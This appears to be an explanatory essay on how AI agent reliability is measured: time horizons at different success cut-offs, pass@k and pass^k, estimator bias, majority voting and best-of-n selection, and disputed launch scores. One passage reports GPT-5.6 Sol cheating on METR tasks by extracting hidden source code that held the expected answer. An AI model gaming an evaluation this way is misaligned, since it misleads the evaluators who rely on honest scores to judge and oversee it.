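METR mainly wanted to measure how fast AI was improving. One of the original paper's main authors explained for METR that the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any model's exact horizon, and called the 80% figure an afterthought and a check on robustness. A 50% horizon suits that purpose because it lies in the middle of the curve and needs the least extrapolation. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the choice. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% across the variations tested, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

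METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. It still expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

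If the trends stay parallel, a stricter cut-off amounts to a delay equal to the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons. In Ord's model, with horizons doubling every seven months, agents reach a given task length at 80% success about a year after they reach it at 50%, and at 99% about three and a half years after. With the 3.6-month doubling time from November, these delays shrink to six months and a little under two years. On the flatter curve of Opus 4.6, even the delay between 50% and 80% is a year.

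Recent results have raised doubts about whether the trends are still parallel. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) listed METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5. Between those figures and the corrected ones for Opus 4.6, half a year later, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. Even before GPT-5, models ranked differently at the two cut-offs. xAI's Grok 4 held the record at 50% with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the record at 80%, with 20 minutes each.

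There is only weak evidence that AI companies are extending what their models sometimes manage faster than what they manage dependably. METR changed its test suite between the two measurements, and that change alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by more than half. The factor of ten for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on its failures on very short tasks, and shrinks to about 4.5 if those count as passes. Finally, the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR points out that a fit with only two numbers per model cannot follow the top and bottom of the curve independently, so a model's 80% horizon may fall when the model improves on very hard tasks.

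METR compared different curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The version that gives every model the same steepness predicted best. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. This result means that the data are too noisy to show a real difference in steepness between models, but it doesn't prove that the two horizons grow together. The data are also too noisy to support METR's expectation about 99%, though it remains a reasonable guess.

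### How many attempts it takes to show a rate

A curve lets testers use results from tasks of other lengths to estimate a success rate. Without one, they have to demonstrate the rate directly, and the number of attempts needed rises steeply as the rate approaches 100%.

Suppose that an agent passes every attempt in a test. To claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is above *p*, testers need enough attempts that an agent with a rate of exactly *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The number of attempts *n* must satisfy

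*p*^*n* ≤ 0.05

For 50% this takes five attempts, because 0.5^5 is about 3%, while 0.5^4 is just over 6%. The table also shows how many attempts are needed if the agent fails once.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Attempts with no failures | Attempts with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 80% roughly triples the number of attempts needed to check that a system meets it, and raising it from 80% to 99% multiplies that number by more than 20. After that, each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as many attempts. Some safety-critical industries demand rates such as one failure in a billion, which nobody can verify by counting attempts alone.

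Used in reverse, the formula shows how little a few attempts without a failure establish. Six passes in six attempts, the most a model can achieve on one task in a usual METR evaluation, support a claim of about a 61% success rate on that task, and eight in eight support 69%.

These numbers are also minimums, and an agent whose true success rate is above the threshold may well fail a test that short. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure. Even at 99.9%, it would fail at least once in about one such test out of four. Testers who want to certify 99% therefore need either an agent that is much better than 99% or a test long enough to allow for several failures.

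For a claim about a kind of work, the 299 attempts must also be on different tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in *each* range of task lengths, and its whole suite has about 230. If the tasks were too alike or too tidy, testers could miss problems that would make an agent fail in real use. Such high success rates are among the hardest to measure, but METR's researcher thinks some work would need a rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because mistakes in it have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

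### Faulty tasks put a ceiling on the score

More tasks don't help if some of them are broken. If a share *f* of the tasks has a wrong answer key or a missing file, so that even a correct attempt fails, then

measured success rate = (1 − *f*) × success rate on the sound tasks

If 2% of tasks are broken, a perfect agent scores 98%, and METR notes that every model's 99% horizon would then be zero. The same faults hardly matter at a 50% cut-off, which an agent can reach by scoring 51% on the sound tasks. METR therefore wants far fewer than 1% of tasks to be faulty before anyone tries to measure a 99% horizon. The airline tasks in τ-bench were far from meeting that standard, and Rabanser and colleagues had to drop almost half of them.

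The same arithmetic complicates comparisons with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for AI on work inside their own companies. For the same models, estimates that use other benchmark scores to extend METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. METR's researchers also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so some gap is expected.

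But real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as set, an objection Naam takes up, and an 80% cut-off is very sensitive to them. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent must pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the corrected curve for Opus 4.6, this would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a tenth of its length and the 50% horizon to a little more than half. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's gap, though on this curve more than 15% of tasks would have to be impossible to explain all of it. A comparison at 50% would be less dramatic and probably fairer.

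A faulty test can also raise a score by accepting work that it should reject. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as passes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures can hide what it would have achieved legitimately.

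### Moving the pass mark

Testers who score attempts by points also have to choose a pass mark. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked how much that choice affects the ranking of models. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, including office workflows, video questions and professional consultations. An attempt earns a score between 0 and 1 for completing the task and recovering from technical errors, but a forbidden action reduces the score to zero. The pass mark is 0.75. Fourteen models attempted each task three times, except that five models without vision skipped the visual tasks. The main ranking counts the tasks that a model passed all three times.

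When Ye and colleagues moved the pass mark between 0.70 and 0.80, the ranking of the 14 models barely changed. The Kendall correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they agree completely, stayed at 0.89 or higher, so at most about five of the 91 pairs can have swapped places. Changing the weight of task completion relative to error recovery changed the ranking by average score even less, with correlations of at least 0.93.

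So a ranking can be sound even if the pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. However, the tested range is narrow, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how far the pass rates moved. If a stricter mark lowered every model's rate by 20 points, the order could stay the same while every model fell below a cut-off it had cleared before. In these results, the order depends more on how many passes each task requires. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shares first place when one pass in three attempts is enough, but drops to a shared fourth when all three must pass.

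## One success in several attempts, or success in every attempt

The two ways of counting attempts that changed the models' ranking on Claw-Eval correspond to two standard measures. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@*k* never falls and pass^*k* never rises, so the same model can score very high on one and very low on the other.

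### Programs that have to work once

Pass@*k* comes from code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early coding model Codex on 164 short Python problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Following Kulal and colleagues (2019), they counted a problem as solved if any of *k* programs passed the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

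A gain like this comes mostly from problems that the model usually fails. On three of the problems, Codex's chances of success with a single program were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With 100 programs, they were practically 100% for the first two and 39% for the third.

The measure assumes that somebody can find the program that works. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests choose the best of *k* programs. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle, and choosing without one is a separate problem. The best temperature also depends on *k*. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one program and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one works.

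### Customers who get one conversation

In customer service, an agent that answers well only on its fifth try is of little use to the customer who got its first answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^*k* in *τ-bench* for work that requires "reliability and consistency". In their benchmark, an agent with a policy document and database tools talks to a customer simulated by a language model. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the only state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and the agent has told the customer everything necessary.

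OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Every attempt at a task started from the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer, and only the wording of the conversation varied.

### Estimating both measures from the same runs

The simplest method is to run each task *k* times and check whether any or all of the runs passed, as Ye and colleagues did with three runs. Chen and colleagues warned that this can give a very noisy estimate of pass@*k*. They instead generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@*k* for values of *k* up to 100.

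Suppose that *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeed. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* different attempts out of the *n*. Of these groups, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes. The share of groups with at least one success and the share with nothing but successes give the two estimates:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

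C(*a*, *k*) is zero if *a* is smaller than *k*. If the attempts are independent, each group is a fair sample of *k* attempts, so both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average whatever the agent's true success rate.

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and *k* = 8, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Every group contains at least six successes, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%.

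One shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, which gives a pass^8 of 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Milletarì and Kundu explain the difference as drawing with or without replacement. The shortcut amounts to drawing eight times from the ten results and putting each one back, so it can count the same success several times instead of requiring eight separate ones.

If the agent's true rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%. The shortcut gives that figure when the agent succeeds in eight of the ten attempts, but the agent won't always succeed eight times. The table shows what testers would find if they repeated the ten attempts many times with such an agent.

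| Successes in ten attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0% | at most 1.7% |
| Average over all repetitions | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The shortcut is too high on average because lucky runs raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. For pass@*k*, the same shortcut is too low. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove these biases, but running many more than *k* attempts per task makes them small. The unbiased estimate needs only *k* attempts per task, but on a single task it can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks. Neither method can estimate the results of repeated attempts if testers run each task once, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that many papers report only pass@1,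 too often from a single run.

Testers also have to enter the number of attempts into the pass@k formula, not the number of unit tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows how entering the number of tests inflates the score. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of its 5 tests gets 100%, even though each program is a single failed attempt.

### How failures are spread over tasks

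Two agents with the same overall success rate of 60% can have very different pass@8 and pass^8 scores. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%, and its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. If the other always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest, both scores are 60%.

The gap between the two measures therefore shows how failures are spread over tasks. It is widest when any task may fail by chance and disappears when the same tasks fail every time. Testers must also estimate pass^*k* for each task before averaging, because raising the overall success rate to the eighth power would give 1.7% for both agents.

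If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would have been 1.9%. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, which means it got some tasks right nearly every time.

The gap can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement training on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five lines of business. Pass@5 and pass@20 did not clearly change, while pass^*k* improved more noticeably. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, with little gain on those it could not solve at all.

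### Results from 2026

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measured both single-attempt success and consistency on 284 software engineering tasks. Agents had to answer questions about a large body of code, write tests for it, or reorganise it without changing what it does. To pass, an agent had to meet every essential item on an expert's checklist and, if the task was to write tests or reorganise code, also pass automated checks. Each agent tried each task three times.

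The best system, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded in 43.5% of single attempts and solved 29.2% of tasks in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by more than half, from 31.6% to 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 3.3 points ahead of Sonnet in single attempts but 8.5 points ahead when all three had to succeed. When GPT-5.4 ran in a minimal program that gave it only a command line, it succeeded in 38.0% of single attempts but still solved 28.9% of tasks every time. Codex seems to have helped mostly with tasks that GPT-5.4 solves only some of the time.

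Small differences in these scores mean little. Raghavendra and colleagues give a margin of 3.3 points either way for the best agent, but they calculated it as if all 852 attempts had been at different tasks. The variance formula of Milletarì and Kundu gives a margin of about 5 points when the score is used to estimate how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to make agents more consistent at desktop work by removing randomness from three openly available models. They set the temperature to zero and configured the servers so that other users' requests could not affect the rounding. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three of three attempts, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. If the models had failed the same tasks every time, pass^3 would have matched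 their single-attempt success rates, but it remained far lower for all three. Clearer instructions helped more, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%.

AI agents still have difficulty doing customer service tasks consistently. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating checkable tasks for agents, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 81.6% on retail tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its pass^4, the rate at which it succeeds in all four attempts at a task, was 56.1%.

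The lowest scores come from accounting. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) had nine models attempt 160 bookkeeping tasks eight times each. A different model led on each measure: Claude Fable 5 on pass@1 with 9.5%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on pass@8 with 21.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol on pass^8 with 2.6%. The leads are tiny, so this is weak evidence that rankings depend on the measure. On pass^8, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about four tasks in all eight attempts, and the next two models solved about three each. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's score runs from 0.6% to 5.2%.

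The table compares these results with the pass^*k* each agent would have if its success rate were the same on every task. If an agent failed the same tasks in every attempt, its pass^*k* would equal its pass@1.

| Agent and tasks | Measured by | *k* | pass@1 | pass^*k* | pass^*k* with equal rates on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail service | Yao and colleagues | 8 | about 61% | about 25% | 1.9% |
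| LOGIGEN-32B, retail service | *LOGIGEN* | 4 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5, desktop work | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, software | Raghavendra and colleagues | 3 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | Raghavendra and colleagues | 3 | 34.9% | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software | Raghavendra and colleagues | 3 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |
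| GPT-5.6 Sol, accounting | Benchek and colleagues | 8 | 8.4% | 2.6% | below 0.1% |

The results are easiest to compare at *k* = 3. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are closer to failing the same tasks on every attempt than to failing at random, while Sonnet 4.6 is closer to random.

### Princeton's broader view of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions covers only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess it and derived four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

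- consistency: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same;
- robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request;
- predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher for the tasks that it gets right;
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do.

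Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. Further runs used reworded instructions, different data formats, or deliberate tool faults with a probability of 20%. Afterwards, the agents rated their own confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the records for rule violations.

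Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but the combined reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several did worse when the same request was reworded. From run to run, they chose similar kinds of action but often in a different order. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, though on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the combined score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

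Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. The formula for outcome consistency may also contribute, since it gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers ten models and 23,392 runs. The four models that did best on very long tasks varied much more from run to run on those tasks than on short ones, while the other six failed more uniformly. Pass^*k* gives no credit for consistent failure, but a low score may reflect either inconsistency or a lack of ability.

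Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own scores because high capability ensures it only near perfect accuracy, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The two agents with a 60% success rate support this argument. They advise demanding more reliability as human supervision decreases. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

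The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. It also ran the agents at temperature zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, adds that the same agent's scores differ substantially between the two benchmarks, so neither benchmark gives a general reliability rating.

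### Objections to the two measures

Pass@*k* approaches 100% as *k* grows for any task on which a system has some chance of success, however small. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, pass@1000 is 99.3%. Random guessing on questions with four possible answers gives a pass@8 of 90%. A high score can therefore overstate ability when a lucky guess can pass or when nobody can pick out the good result. But the measure was meant for work in which one good result is enough and tests can recognise it, and for such work the rise with *k* reflects a real benefit of trying again. Scores also don't always get close to 100% in practice. Codex left almost 30% of the problems unsolved after 100 programs each, and no model got more than 21.5% of the accounting tasks right in eight attempts.

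Pass^*k* has the opposite problem, because it falls as *k* rises. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%, and there is no general reason to prefer 8 to 3 or 100. Choosing *k* is another way of setting the cut-off. An agent needs a success rate of 79% to have an even chance of passing every attempt at a task if *k* is 3, and 92% if *k* is 8. Someone who knows how often a job comes up can choose *k* accordingly. If testers publish the number of successes on each task, readers can calculate the result for any *k* up to the number of attempts.

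Both measures also depend on the attempts being independent, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that runs may share conditions such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. Suppose that an agent always succeeds when a web service is working and always fails when it is down, and that the service is down on 40% of days. Eight runs on the same day have a 60% chance of all succeeding, but eight runs on eight different days have only a 1.7% chance. Testers who do all the runs in one afternoon would think that the agent either can or can't do the task. They can reduce this risk by spreading the runs over time. A large difference between the measured score and the score expected from independent runs is a reason to look for a shared cause.

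The most practical objection to pass^*k* is that it repeats one identical situation, while a shop rarely handles the same refund eight times. Repetition still matters for fairness. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, so customers with the same claim get different answers. But repeating one situation doesn't show how the agent will handle customers who behave differently. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities and found a task with a pass rate of 50% for some personalities and 100% for others. Their customer-support test had only 19 conversations, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a shop that tests its agent only on patient, polite customers could not detect it.

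## Majority votes, best-of-n selection and disputed launch scores

Pass@*k* uses the answer key to find a correct result among several attempts. A system can instead choose among its attempts itself and submit only one result. Both methods raise scores, and AI companies have used both when announcing new models. Since 2023, several of these announcements have led to disputes about whether their scores were comparable.

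### Whose attempts are they?

Extra attempts belong to the system if it chooses among them using only information that it would also have in real use. They belong to the examiner if the choice requires the answer key. Four kinds of selector are common:

- an all-knowing grader checks every attempt against the answer key, which gives pass@*k*;
- a majority vote submits the most frequent answer, which charts label cons@*n* or maj@*n*;
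- a checker, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a model trained to score results, picks the result that it rates highest, which is best-of-*n*;
- the user looks at several results and keeps one.

How much a user gains from extra proposals depends on how well the user can recognize a correct one. Unlike the supervisor in the refund example, a customer who can't tell a correct refund from a wrong one does no better with five proposals than with one.

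Evaluators also repeat attempts just to measure more precisely. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which explains the scores of a model Meta launched in April 2026, averages 15 attempts per problem on SWE-Bench Verified, which still gives a pass@1 score. On ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, Meta reports pass@5, so one correct answer in five attempts is enough. A score based on 15 attempts can therefore be stricter than one based on five.

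### What a vote does to the success rate

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. If the model answers five times independently and submits the majority answer, it is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 ≈ 68%

On a question the model gets right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its success rate to 32%. The table shows the success rates with more samples, and what the model would score on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

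| Samples | Vote on a 60% question | Vote on a 40% question | Vote, whole test | pass@*k*, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 96% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | over 99.9% |

On this test, voting makes the model far more consistent without making it any more accurate, while pass@*k* soon approaches 100%.

If there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. When a model solves a calculation 30% of the time, the right answer may win if the model's mistakes all lead to different numbers, but not if one mistake accounts for 40% of its answers. As the number of samples grows, the success rate of a vote levels off at the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most frequent one.

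In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how early that happens. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@*k* rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the most that any of these improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The additional problems solved under pass@*k* were ones the model gets right in perhaps 1% of its samples or fewer, so the correct answer hardly ever wins a vote.

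These results come from a single reward model and from models that are weak by today's standards, so a better checker might recover more of the gap. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to easier problems in which the model had reached the listed answer, and found correct reasoning in over 90% of them. This gives some reason to expect that a better checker could identify correct solutions by their reasoning.

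Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays or two software fixes are almost never identical, even if both are good. And the attempts must have no lasting effects. A refund agent can vote on the amount before it pays, but it can't issue the same refund five times and then reverse four of the payments.

### Checkers make mistakes too

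Best-of-*n* can work on essays and software, provided that the checker is good enough. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a checker accepts every right result but also accepts a wrong one with probability *b*. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the share of submitted results that are right is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

With *b* at 5%, a system that succeeds in 60% of single attempts reaches 97%. One that succeeds in 5% of them reaches 51%. That is a tenfold improvement, but almost half of the submitted results are still wrong, however many more attempts the system makes.

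A proof checker for formal mathematics has a *b* close to zero, but software test suites are less dependable. Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each issue in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with all 250, while the best single-attempt score of any system at the time was 43%. The same tests selected the successful attempt and graded it, so the 56% is a pass@250. A developer would get that benefit only if they had an equally good test suite before anyone had fixed the issue. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the issues, so some attempts could pass by luck. Excluding those issues made little difference to the overall result.

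### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, December 2023

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on it, scoring 90.04% against the experts' 89.8%. The team gave the previous record as 86.4%, GPT-4's score.

The two models' scores came from different methods. GPT-4 gave one answer per question, after a prompt containing five example questions. Ultra generated 32 answers per question, each with written reasoning. If enough of them agreed, it submitted the most common one. Otherwise, it submitted a single answer generated without written reasoning. The Gemini Team's table contains the matching figures.

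| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, five examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 sampled answers with written reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first row, and Ultra leads by about the same amount in the second. The team had published the figures needed for a fair comparison, but its text compared Ultra's higher score with GPT-4's lower one. The claim about human experts also depended on the selector, because a plain vote among the 32 answers gave Ultra only 85.0%.

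The same thing happened on a smaller scale with MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. The team reported that Ultra led GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can read images, by more than five points, but it used a 32-sample vote for Ultra and a single attempt for GPT-4V. With one attempt each, the lead was 2.6 points.

### Grok 3 and o3-mini, February 2025

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which suits voting well, and the score came from a vote among 64 samples. xAI's charts set such votes beside a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and showed no vote for that model. An OpenAI employee objected publicly. Data Phoenix lists the figures on both sides.

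| Model | Single attempt | Vote among 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Both of xAI's Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on single attempts. With majority voting over 64 samples, both scored above o3-mini-high's single-attempt result, and the order of the two Grok models reversed. The charts didn't show whether o3-mini-high would have kept its lead if it had also been given 64 samples.

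Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI had only copied what OpenAI did in its own charts. OpenAI had also mixed votes and single attempts, but as Data Phoenix points out, it had given the vote to its older model, o1. That made OpenAI's claim harder to meet, though the new model's single attempts still beat o1, while the mixing in xAI's charts made xAI's claim easier to meet.

In its favour, xAI had labelled the votes and also published its single-attempt scores. It could also have made a fair comparison. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on the previous year's AIME, on graduate-level science questions and on a coding benchmark.

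### Systems that select for themselves

Later in 2025, companies presented selection as part of their systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports two scores for each new model on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the issues and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%. For the "high compute" scores of 79.4% and 80.2%, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the code's existing tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This selection did not use the hidden tests that graded the result.

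These attempts therefore count as part of the system under the rule about answer keys. But Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, and the scoring model was internal, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement. If the cut-off is 80%, Sonnet 4 counts as able to do this work only if selection is allowed. Anthropic continued the practice with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists 77.2%, or 82.0% with parallel attempts.

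xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 went a step further, because customers could buy the more expensive arrangement. Scientific American reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and 38.6% when it could use tools. Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same question, scored 44.4%. Two rivals with tools had 26.9% and 24.9%. Grok 4 was ahead of them even with one agent, so here the extra agents only widened the lead.

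### How companies label scores in 2026

Meta's Muse Spark has a "Contemplating" mode that also uses several agents in parallel. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta compared this mode with the most intensive modes of its rivals, Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro. That is a much fairer comparison than one with a single attempt. Muse Spark's reported scores are much higher in this mode. *Life After Llama* cites an independent measurement of 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in the ordinary "Thinking" mode, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (44.7%) and GPT-5.4 (41.6%). It also cites Meta's own figure of 58% in Contemplating mode. Different testers produced the 39.9% and 58% scores, so the extra agents may not explain all of the gap. Meta says that it graded only the final answer, but it doesn't say how many candidate answers went into it.

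OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports repeated attempts well on one benchmark, SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI also gives both figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.9% and 68.7%, and uses the single-attempt scores in its main table.

The same post caused a dispute about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. It lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the two scores did not come from the same test. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness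 preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even at a reasoning effort of "none".

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,000 and the 99.9% run cost $19,000, so higher spending does not explain the difference. OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use and don't target the benchmark. That is a good reason to report the higher score, but the score shouldn't be compared with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol also did much better with such settings, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results by harness.

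Some of Astra's scores also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described another possibility, that companies rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve.

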